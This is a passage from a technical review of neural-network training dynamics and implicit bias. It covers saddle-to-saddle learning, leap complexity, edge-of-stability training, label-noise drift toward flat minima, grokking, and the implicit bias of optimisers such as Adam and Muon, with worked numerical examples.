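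Training from small random weights comes close to these relations for different reasons in linear networks and linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention. In linear networks, every unit grows fastest along the strongest pattern in the data, so all the units line up and the weight matrix becomes nearly rank one. In linear self-attention, training greatly amplifies small differences between the starting weights, because the size $v$ of a unit grows roughly as $dv/dt = v^2$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when the other is still at 0.04. Under $dv/dt = v$, the larger would always be only 25 per cent ahead. Linear self-attention therefore develops a few large units among many small ones, rather than a low-rank matrix shared by all of them.

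Zhang and colleagues derived predictions from this difference and tested them in simulations. Adding units hardly changed the loss curve of a linear network, but it shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because with more randomly initialized units, others start closer in size to the largest. When all the pattern strengths were equal, the linear network lost every plateau except the first and learned all the patterns together, but self-attention still learned in stages.

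The stages also depend on the starting weights. Large random weights are far from satisfying any of the relations that make a network act like a narrower one, so the stages generally disappear. In a linear network, however, large low-rank weights did produce stages, though without the initial plateau. When the starting rank was just high enough to fit the data, the loss fell rapidly without any plateau, and the network still reached a low-rank solution. A smooth loss curve therefore does not by itself show that a network is in the lazy regime.

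Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not usually learn by moving from saddle to saddle, even from small weights. The weights of a two-layer tanh network do become nearly rank one early in training, because tanh is nearly linear close to zero. But tanh does not scale with its input as ReLU does, and a rank-one relation between the network's units does not generally persist.

### Staircases and leaps

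In the linear example, both patterns are equally complex. Abbe and colleagues studied targets whose parts differ in complexity. The inputs are $d$ random coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target depends on only a few of them. Compare these two targets:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

The first, called a staircase, has more terms but is much easier to learn. At the start of training, a product of $k$ coordinates adds a term of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ to the gradient for each of those coordinates. With $d = 100$, that is about 1 for $z_1$ and 0.001 for the product of four. In the staircase, the network quickly finds $z_1$, then the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to find, and so on. The single product has no lower-order terms, so SGD has to find all four coordinates at once from a very weak signal.

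Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty with a quantity called the leap. When the terms of the target are added one at a time, each introduces some number of new coordinates. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the order that makes that largest number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD, using a new example at each step, learns a target of leap $k$ in about $d^{k-1}$ steps, or $d$ steps if $k = 1$.

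| Target | Leap | Predicted steps for $d = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | 100 |
| $z_1 + z_2 + z_2z_3z_4$ | 2 | 100 |
| $z_1z_2z_3 + z_2z_3z_4$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The staircase does not help a lazy network, because its kernel is fixed. A fixed-kernel method needs on the order of $d^4$ examples to learn any target of degree 4, or 100 million when $d = 100$, whatever lower-degree terms the target contains.

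In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on inputs with 100 coordinates. The target had four terms, which were $z_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The test error dropped four separate times. The network learned $z_1$ in roughly $d$ steps, each of the next two terms in roughly $d^3$, and the last in roughly $d^4$, which matches leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

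Their proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gaussian inputs and a particular class of targets. The layers are trained one at a time with modified SGD steps. The proof shows the saddle-to-saddle path only when the leaps get larger as training proceeds. Because each step uses a new example, the result is about how long SGD takes to learn a function, and it leaves open which function SGD would find among those that fit a fixed training set.

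The single product is an example of a function that is easy to express but hard to find. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study this gap in a simplified model of training with noisy gradients. Once the relevant $k$ coordinates are known, a network can compute their product with a number of hidden units proportional to $k$, however many irrelevant coordinates there are. Discovering those coordinates requires the number of new examples multiplied by the effective width to be of order $d^{k-1}$. The effective width counts how many substantially different features the hidden units provide. For $k = 4$ and $d = 100$, ignoring constants, a learner with 10,000 examples would need an effective width of about 100.

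### What is still unproved for deep nonlinear networks

The complete training path is known for a few simple models. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) determined which saddles gradient flow visits in two-layer diagonal linear networks, and when it jumps between them, in the limit as the initialization shrinks to zero. The path starts at the zero vector, activates coordinates one after another, and ends at the solution with the smallest L1 norm, which Woodworth and colleagues had already identified as the endpoint in this limit.

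No comparable result exists for deep nonlinear networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded stationary points and the persistent relations between units exist at any depth, but they analyse movement between saddles only in two-layer networks, partly by heuristic arguments. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), Kumar and Haupt prove that if gradient flow in a deep homogeneous network starts close enough to a saddle where some units are zero, it stays nearby for some time. During that time, the small weights remain small but settle into a direction. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle with more active units. They describe a proof for the whole course of training as an open problem.

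Most of the progress concerns the first escape, from the saddle at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that in the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times every other. This guarantees only a fairly weak preference for low rank in later layers, since the guaranteed factor is just 2 at layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that further saddles of increasing rank follow.

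In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) worked out how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activations such as tanh. Its length depends on how many layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, and the total depth changes only the constants. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long with two such layers, 10 times as long with three and 100 times as long with four. With a finite training budget, training could therefore end before the network learns anything.

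The same paper also gives a case in which a network starts learning several features together rather than one at a time. This happens when the network has a single output and the target is a sum of several nonlinear features. Near the origin the network is almost linear in its input, so its early growth depends only on the average product of the label and the input, a single vector to which every feature contributes. "One unit of complexity per escape" therefore describes some networks well, but not all.

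### What trained networks learn first

In experiments, nonlinear networks also learn simple functions first, although researchers measure simplicity in different ways. One measure is frequency. Any reasonable function of a number can be written as a sum of waves, and a slowly varying function consists mostly of low-frequency waves, which have few cycles. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) found that networks learn the low-frequency part of a target function before the high-frequency part, a tendency called spectral bias.

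In the lazy regime, the fixed kernel explains this order. Each component of the error shrinks at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel, much as in a linear model. If the eigenvalue for a wave with $k$ cycles is $1/k^2$, then under gradient flow the error in a wave with one cycle halves by $t = 0.69$, while the error in a wave with ten cycles halves only by $t = 69$. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, note that the kernels of commonly used architectures strongly favour simple functions.

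This mechanism differs from the one in the two-pattern example. A fixed kernel determines how fast the network learns each wave, independently of the labels, so doubling the size of one wave in the target does not make the network learn a given fraction of it sooner. By contrast, the two-layer linear network learns a stronger pattern in less time. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues that outside the lazy regime, a fixed set of waves may also be the wrong measure of simplicity, since image-denoising networks learn components that are smooth relative to the structure of their data.

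Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers and found that SGD first learns a function close to a linear one. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), Refinetti and colleagues (2023) showed that networks first use differences between the class means, then differences in covariance, and only later higher-order statistics. This order is called distributional simplicity bias. Belrose and colleagues extended the finding to real data. They found U-shaped loss curves on data that match the real classes only in their low-order statistics. The loss falls while the network relies on those statistics, then rises as the network comes to depend on details that the matched data lack.

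For inputs of $+1$ and $-1$, this order agrees with the staircase results. If the label is $x_1$, the two classes have different means. If the label is $x_1x_2$, the means are equal but the covariances differ, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in one class and always differ in the other. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, any three coordinates have the same distribution in both classes, so a network that uses only means, covariances and third-order statistics can do no better than guessing.

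Language models show a similar progression. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that very early in training, a model's predictions follow the overall frequency of each token (a word or part of a word). Soon afterwards they follow bigram probabilities, which depend only on the preceding token, and then trigram probabilities, which depend on the two preceding tokens. Biderman and colleagues report that this order holds across model sizes and architectures. They also cite Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that early in training, a small part of the network comes to compute bigram predictions.

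### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks simply learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in natural data. The two-pattern example fits this explanation. If both patterns have strength 1 but the first input makes up 80 per cent of the training examples, each equation gains a factor equal to its pattern's frequency, and the half-way times become 4.3 and 17.3. The patterns are equally simple, so only frequency determines which one the network learns first.

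The evidence from language models fits both readings. A three-token sequence never occurs more often than the two-token sequences it contains, so the training data generally contains more examples of the simpler patterns. The evidence from the protein-structure model OpenFold also fits both. Its early predictions look like the final structure flattened onto the one or two dimensions along which it varies most. This could reflect a preference for low rank or just the greater strength of those dimensions.

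But frequency in the data cannot be the whole explanation. When all inputs are equally likely, both terms of the target $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ contribute equally to its variance. Yet the leap conjecture predicts that with 100 coordinates SGD learns the first term in about 100 steps and the second in about 10,000. The size of the initial gradients suggests that SGD would still learn $z_1$ first unless its coefficient were about a thousand times smaller than the product's. Spectral bias in the lazy regime is another counterexample, because the kernel favours low-frequency waves even when all the waves in the target are equally large.

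The evidence suggests that both the data and the architecture affect the order in which a network learns patterns. A pattern's strength or frequency in the data affects how soon the network learns it, but the architecture makes some patterns much harder to learn than others of equal strength. Nobody has established how much each factor contributes for natural images and text. A direct test would need training data in which a complex pattern is common and a simple one is rare.

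### When an early solution blocks later ones

In the two-pattern example, learning the first pattern does not slow down the second, because the patterns concern different training examples, but learning one feature does slow the other when both predict the same labels. Suppose a diagonal network, $w_i = a_ib_i$, is trained with the logistic loss, and every training example has the label-signed point (4, 1), so that either feature alone could classify them all correctly. The two layers start out equal, with each $w_i$ at 0.001. Both weights then grow exponentially, the first at four times the rate of the second. Their growth rates share a multiplier that shrinks as the score rises, which slows them both.

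When the score reaches 10, the first weight is 2.5 and the second only 0.007. The multiplier has fallen to about 0.00005, so learning has almost stopped. If a new input lacks the first feature, the score is 0.007 and the network gives the two labels almost equal probability, even though the second feature predicted every training label. More training does not help, because the second weight would reach 1 only when the first was about a billion. Researchers use the term gradient starvation for this effect, in which learning one feature first removes the gradient the network needs to learn the other.

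Training examples that the first feature misclassifies prevent starvation of the second. If a few examples have the label-signed point (−4, 1), increasing the first weight raises their loss, and no set of weights fits all the data without the second feature. Those examples keep producing a large gradient until the network has learned the second feature. Starvation is therefore most serious when the simple feature classifies every training example correctly.

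Training can also stop at a simple function that does not fit all the data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved this for a regression problem in which each label is a linear function of the input plus noise. With small starting weights, the hidden units first change direction while staying small. With few examples, the number of directions they may settle in can be very large, and for $n$ orthogonal inputs it grows like $2^n$. With many examples, the possible directions come close to the only two that exist for the true distribution in this problem. The units gather around these two directions, and from then on even a very wide network acts like one with two units.

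That network cannot fit the noise. It ends as an almost linear function, the difference of two ReLU functions that are each a least-squares fit to one half of the data. The training loss stays above zero, although the full network could reach zero, because training has ended at a local minimum rather than a saddle, and no small change lowers the loss. This helps prediction here because the unfitted part of the labels is noise. If that part had been a real but complicated pattern, the same process would have prevented the network from learning it.

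The theorem requires on the order of $d^3\log d$ examples, which is about 2,300 in 10 dimensions and 4.6 million in 100, ignoring constants. It also assumes that the inputs are symmetric around zero and lie away from the boundary between the two halves, and that each unit's outgoing weight starts at least twice as large as its incoming weights. Boursier and Flammarion relate the result to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These models can memorise a small training set, but with enough images they generalise, and what they learn barely depends on which images were used. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually fit all their training labels.

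## Does the selection continue after the training data are fitted?

With squared error, gradient flow stops at the first interpolating solution it reaches. Ordinary training can keep moving, because it takes finite steps, usually with noisy gradients, and often shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Each of these can carry a network from one solution that fits the data to another. (With the logistic loss, the margin also keeps growing, as described earlier.)

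### Minima too sharp for the step size

Near a minimum, the loss along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is roughly $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the displacement from the minimum. As in the linear model, each gradient step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With $\eta = 0.01$ the threshold is 200. Each step halves the magnitude of $x$ at a curvature of 150 and increases it by 50 per cent at 250.

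The sharpness at a given setting of the weights is the largest curvature of the loss there, measured by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size, unless it lands there exactly. For a step size of 0.01, this threshold is 200. In a linear model with squared error, every solution has the same curvature, so the threshold only limits which step sizes can be used. In a network, the curvature varies between solutions, so the step size rules out those above the threshold.

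A simple example has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss $50yx^2$ with $y$ positive. Every point with $x = 0$ has zero loss and a sharpness of $100y$. Suppose gradient descent starts at $x = 0.001$ and $y = 2.1$, where the sharpness is about 210, with a step size of 0.01. At first $x$ changes sign at every step, and its magnitude grows by about 10 per cent each time. After about 60 steps the magnitude reaches 0.15, and the loss has risen from 0.0001 to about 2. The slope of the loss in $y$ is $50x^2$, which is positive whenever $x$ is nonzero, so each step also lowers $y$. Once $y$ is below 2, the oscillations in $x$ shrink, and training settles near $y = 1.89$, at a sharpness of 189. Gradient flow from the same starting point would barely move.

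### The edge of stability

Real networks routinely reach this threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the whole training set at each step. With very small steps, the sharpness rose almost continually, which they call progressive sharpening. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, the weights began to oscillate, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training then recovered. In the regime called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss fell over the long run but not at every step.

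The threshold constrains the path that training takes. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only near the new threshold of 300. Avoiding the constraint altogether requires very small steps. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG network (a standard convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so gradient descent could follow that path stably only with a step size below 0.0009. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, it usually drops at the end of training as the margins grow, so the threshold may no longer constrain the path at that point, although it has already changed the path taken earlier.

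The two-weight valley shows why the oscillations don't simply blow up, and the same argument works in general. Let $\bar w$ be the average position of the weights, $S$ the sharpness, $u$ the direction of greatest curvature and $x$ the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS(\bar w)\,u + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

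As $x$ swings between positive and negative values, the second term averages to zero. The third does not, because $x^2$ is never negative, so the oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged over the oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S(w)\cdot(-\nabla L(w))}{\|\nabla S(w)\|^2}$$

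Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the oscillation. It is chosen to keep the sharpness at $2/\eta$ whenever gradient flow would push it higher. Below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the path is ordinary gradient flow. Substituting $\sigma^2$ into the equation removes the part of each movement that would raise the sharpness, so the central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where $S \le 2/\eta$. A larger step size makes training faster and this region smaller.

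A more general version handles several unstable directions at once. On a small vision transformer trained with $\eta = 0.01$, the sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second curvature reached 200 after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout and correctly predicted the size of the oscillations, while gradient flow drifted away. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the loss never rises along the central flow, though it falls no faster than under gradient flow from the same weights.

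The derivation is informal and covers only training on the full dataset. Its predictions get worse with larger steps, and they were wrong more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that training on a small function they constructed ends with the sharpness just below $2/\eta$. For realistic nonlinear networks, Simon and colleagues list two open problems: explaining progressive sharpening quantitatively, and explaining how the curvature penalty changes what the network learns.

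### A slow drift caused by noise

SGD's sampling noise disappears at an interpolating solution, because the gradient on every example is zero there. Noise persists in label-noise SGD, a variant that adds a fresh random error, say $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, to a label each time it uses that label. The weights then keep jittering around a perfect fit, and in the valley described above, jitter in $x$ lowers $y$ just as the oscillations did.

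Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that an interpolating solution attracts this process only if, compared with nearby solutions that also fit, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta, x_i)\|^2$$

At a perfect fit with squared error, this expression is proportional to the total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. In a linear model the gradients are the inputs, so the expression is the same for every solution and there is no drift. The same holds for any network with only its output layer trained.

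The drift is slow. With batch size $B$, the jitter in each curved direction has a variance of about $\eta\delta^2/2B$, and each step multiplies the jitter's effect by $\eta$ again, so the movement per step is proportional to $\eta^2$. Crossing a fixed distance takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, a hundred times as many at $\eta = 0.001$ as at 0.01. The first analysis covered only about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, too few for a noticeable change when $\eta$ is small. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) described the path over the full $1/\eta^2$ steps in the limit of small $\eta$.

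For larger steps, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, showed that the process reaches an approximate stationary point of the training loss plus a small multiple of a curvature penalty. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ contributes

$$-\frac{1}{2\eta}\log\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\right)$$

which is close to $\lambda/4$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a curvature of 190, near the stability threshold, the contribution is about 150 instead of 47.5. Large steps therefore penalise the sharpest directions disproportionately.

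They also tested whether label noise can improve a network that already fits the training data but predicts badly. They started a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from two such solutions. One, from full-batch gradient descent, had 76 per cent test accuracy. The other, from memorising random labels before training on the true ones, had 48 per cent. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either solution. When each label was flipped at random with probability 0.2, training moved to flatter solutions. The first run matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1 per cent of it.

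This is direct evidence that selection can continue among solutions that fit, but the label noise has to be added deliberately. Damian and colleagues also constructed an example in which minibatch noise makes the weights cycle forever, so no fixed penalty describes the effect of minibatch noise in general.

### When is the flattest solution a simple function?

The answer depends on the parameterisation. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs, Blanc and colleagues showed that the favoured solutions switch between bending upwards and bending downwards as few times as the data allow. In one comparison, the final curve had length 5.2 after training without label noise and 4.3 after training with it. Using label noise, they also recovered a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Without label noise, gradient descent from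 this large start fitted the measurements but did not recover the matrix.

Diagonal linear networks, with $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, show exactly what is being minimised. For one training example, the total curvature at a perfect fit is $4\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)x_i^2$, and the least it can be for a given $w$ is $4\sum_i|w_i|x_i^2$. For the earlier example, the input (1, 2) with label 5, this gives:

| Weights that fit | Least total curvature |
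|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | 40 |
| (1, 2) | 36 |
| (5, 0) | 20 |

Label noise drives the network towards (5, 0), whereas gradient flow from a small start goes to (0, 2.5). Both solutions are sparse, but they use different inputs. With many examples whose coordinates all have the same variance, the weighting becomes roughly equal across coordinates, and the drift favours a small L1 norm. In that setting, Li and colleagues proved that training with label noise needs only on the order of $\kappa\ln d$ examples to learn a target with $\kappa$ nonzero weights out of $d$, even after a lazy start. The least-L1 solution needs a similar number.

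Gatmiry, Li and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for a nonlinear network in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024). The network sums the outputs of its hidden units, whose activation is a function such as $z^3 + z$. If the training inputs are linearly independent, gradient descent with label noise and small enough steps reaches the flattest interpolating solution from any starting point. In that solution, all the hidden units receive the same input on each example, so the network uses a single feature. Linear independence requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. In simulations with more examples than dimensions, the hidden units gathered into a few clusters.

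In this network, flatter solutions divide the output more evenly between units. Suppose the outputs of two units with activation $z^3$ must add up to 2. If both units receive an input of 1, the total curvature is 2, up to a constant factor. If one unit produces the whole output, its input is about 1.26 and the curvature is about 2.52, up to the same factor. In the diagonal network, flatness instead favors concentrating on one coordinate. Low curvature can mean a simple function in both networks, but the measure of simplicity differs.

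### Does a flat minimum predict well?

Many researchers have suggested that networks at flat minima predict better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network without changing its function. For example, the network $b\max(0, ax)$ fits a single training example with input 1 and label 1 for all positive weights with $ab = 1$. These weights all express the same function, but the sharpness is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. Since both settings make identical predictions, sharpness alone cannot determine how good the predictions are.

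The results about training concern weights, so the objection does not affect them, but it does limit what they imply about functions. With a step size of 0.1 the threshold is 20, so gradient descent cannot settle at (10, 0.1), but it can settle at (1, 1) and learn the same function. Some of the drift towards flatness only rebalances the layers in this way. However, there is a limit to how flat rescaling can make a solution. If the label were 11, the weights would need $ab = 11$, and the sharpness would be at least 22 however we balanced them. A step size excludes a function only when even the flattest weights that produce it have a sharpness above the threshold.

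The experimental evidence is mixed on whether sharpness predicts generalization. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 candidate predictors of the gap between training and test performance. Some measures based on sharpness were among the best. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used sharpness measures that don't change when the weights are rescaled, and included larger models trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned transformers. Sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings helped generalization in some set-ups and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper models did better on data from a different distribution.

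Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found two-layer ReLU networks in which every flattest solution predicts well, and others in which some flattest solutions predict badly. In one of these other cases, algorithms that minimise sharpness still found solutions that predict well, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

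In a review, Min, MacDonald and Vidal, in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias, and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, credit the good generalisation of networks trained with large steps to self-stabilisation and a bias towards flat minima. That may be right for particular architectures and datasets. In the ResNet-18 runs with label noise, for instance, test accuracy closely followed total curvature. But the comparisons across architectures and tasks don't support flatness as a general explanation. (Flat minima also occupy more volume in weight space, which matters for the experiments with random weights discussed later.)

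### Grokking

In some tasks a network fits the training data early, predicts new data no better than chance for a long time, and then learns to predict it almost perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this grokking in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets*. They trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97, representing each number as an arbitrary symbol. With half of the division table as training data, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

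Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network represents the numbers $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines at a few frequencies $k$ and gives each possible answer $c$ a score roughly proportional to

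$$\sum_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. One frequency would not be enough in practice, because the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.998 and the correct answer 1. A wrong answer that nearly matches at one frequency usually does badly at others, so adding the terms widens the gap. The network in the main analysis used five frequencies.

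This mechanism developed gradually. The network memorised the training pairs in about the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the general mechanism grew alongside the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues showed this by removing the mechanism's frequencies from the output, which increased the training loss. Test accuracy jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, as the network lost what it had memorised.

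Weight decay seems to drive the shift, because it favours a mechanism that handles all the pairs with smaller weights than memorisation requires. Nanda and colleagues did not see grokking without some form of regularisation. Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped more than any other change they tried, though some networks generalised without it given enough data. Since weight decay is an explicit penalty, a bias that depends on it is not strictly implicit. In the limiting case described by Simon and colleagues, training with an infinitesimal penalty first minimises the loss and then, over a much longer time, the norm of the weights.

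The diagonal network shows how one run can pass from one preference to another. Add weight decay of strength $\mu$ to gradient flow from a starting scale $\alpha$. The product $u_iv_i$, which used to stay at $\alpha^2$, now shrinks as $\alpha^2e^{-2\mu t}$, while the ratio $u_i/v_i$ still changes only through the loss. At time $t$ the network is therefore almost exactly where it would have ended without weight decay from a start of scale $\alpha e^{-\mu t}$. With $\alpha = 10$, $\mu = 0.001$ and the same training example, the earlier table of starting scales becomes a timeline:

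| Time | Equivalent starting scale | Weights | Output on the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 2,303 | 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 4,605 | 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 6,908 | 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

The network fits the training example before time 0.01, and its output on that example stays within 0.001 of the label from then on. Nearly all the change in its predictions on other inputs comes when training has run hundreds of thousands of times as long.

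In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proved a general version for homogeneous networks with a large starting scale $\alpha$ and weak weight decay $\mu$. Training first reaches the solution of a fixed kernel and stays near it until about time $(\ln\alpha)/\mu$, which is 2,303 in the example. After a further period that is short compared with that wait, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest norm or, in classification, the largest margin. They also produced grokking on modular addition with a two-layer ReLU network. The theorem does not directly cover the transformers above, which are not homogeneous and were trained with an adaptive optimiser.

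The later solution is not necessarily better. If the true weights in the diagonal example are (0, 2.5), the drift improves the predictions, but if they are (1, 2), it makes correct predictions wrong. Lyu and colleagues constructed datasets on which test accuracy starts nearly perfect and later collapses, which they called "misgrokking".

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why runs without weight decay often fail to grok. A classifier that fits its data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, as in the linear case. But in 32-bit arithmetic, when the correct answer's score exceeds the others by about 17, rounding makes the gradient on that example exactly zero, and learning stops. They replaced the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with a function that avoids this rounding, and networks then grokked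 without any regularisation. At least in those tasks, weight decay speeds up the shift to a general solution but is not necessary for it.

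## Does a different optimiser select a different solution?

Most of the results so far are about gradient descent, but researchers train most large networks with other optimisers, usually Adam or, more recently, Muon. Different optimisers can produce classifiers that label new inputs differently, even when the training data is the same.

### Steepest descent under a chosen norm

For a step of a given length, gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Which direction that is depends on how we measure length. Given a norm $\|\cdot\|$ and a gradient $g$, steepest descent moves the weights along

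$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\|\Delta\|=1} g\cdot\Delta$$

With the Euclidean (L2) norm, $\Delta$ points along $-g$, as in gradient descent. If length means the largest change in any one weight (the L∞ norm), the best step changes every weight by the full amount and uses only the sign of each slope, which gives sign descent. If length means the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent.

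Suppose a linear classifier has one training example, the input (1, 2) with label +1. The gradient is always a negative multiple of (1, 2), so each method moves from zero in a straight line.

| Method | Direction | L2 margin | L∞ margin | L1 margin | Score on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (L2) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 | −1 |
| Sign descent (L∞) | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
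| Coordinate descent (L1) | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −2 |

All three classifiers fit the example, but sign descent labels the new input (3, −2) positive and the other two label it negative. Each method reaches the largest margin in its own norm.

The same holds for any separable data. Take the exponential loss $L = \sum_i e^{-w\cdot z_i}$ on $n$ label-signed points, and let $w^*$ be a separator of norm 1 with the largest margin $\gamma$. Moving along $w^*$ raises every score $w\cdot z_i$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so $\log L$ falls at least that fast. Steepest descent lowers $\log L$ at least as fast as moving along $w^*$ does. After a path of length $s$ from zero, made of infinitely small steps, every score is therefore at least $\gamma s - \log n$. The norm of the weights is at most the path length $s$, so the margin is at least $\gamma - (\log n)/s$, which approaches $\gamma$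 as the path grows.

According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gunasekar and colleagues proved the result for linear models in 2018. Tsilivis and colleagues (2025) extended it to homogeneous networks. For these networks, as with plain gradient descent, the limit is guaranteed only to be a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem in the chosen norm.

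### Where Adam and Muon fit in

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v + \varepsilon}$$

The stability constant $\varepsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly, $m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt v$ is close to $|g|$, so $m/\sqrt v$ is close to $+1$ or $-1$ and Adam behaves like sign descent.

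Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradient over recent steps and then sets all the nonzero singular values of the average to 1, a process called orthogonalisation. Apart from the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4 as one of the models trained with Muon.

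*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* covers both optimisers on homogeneous networks that are smooth in their weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. If the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin, the limit under Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$ is a KKT point of the L∞ margin-maximisation problem. The same holds for Muon with exact orthogonalisation, except that the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer.

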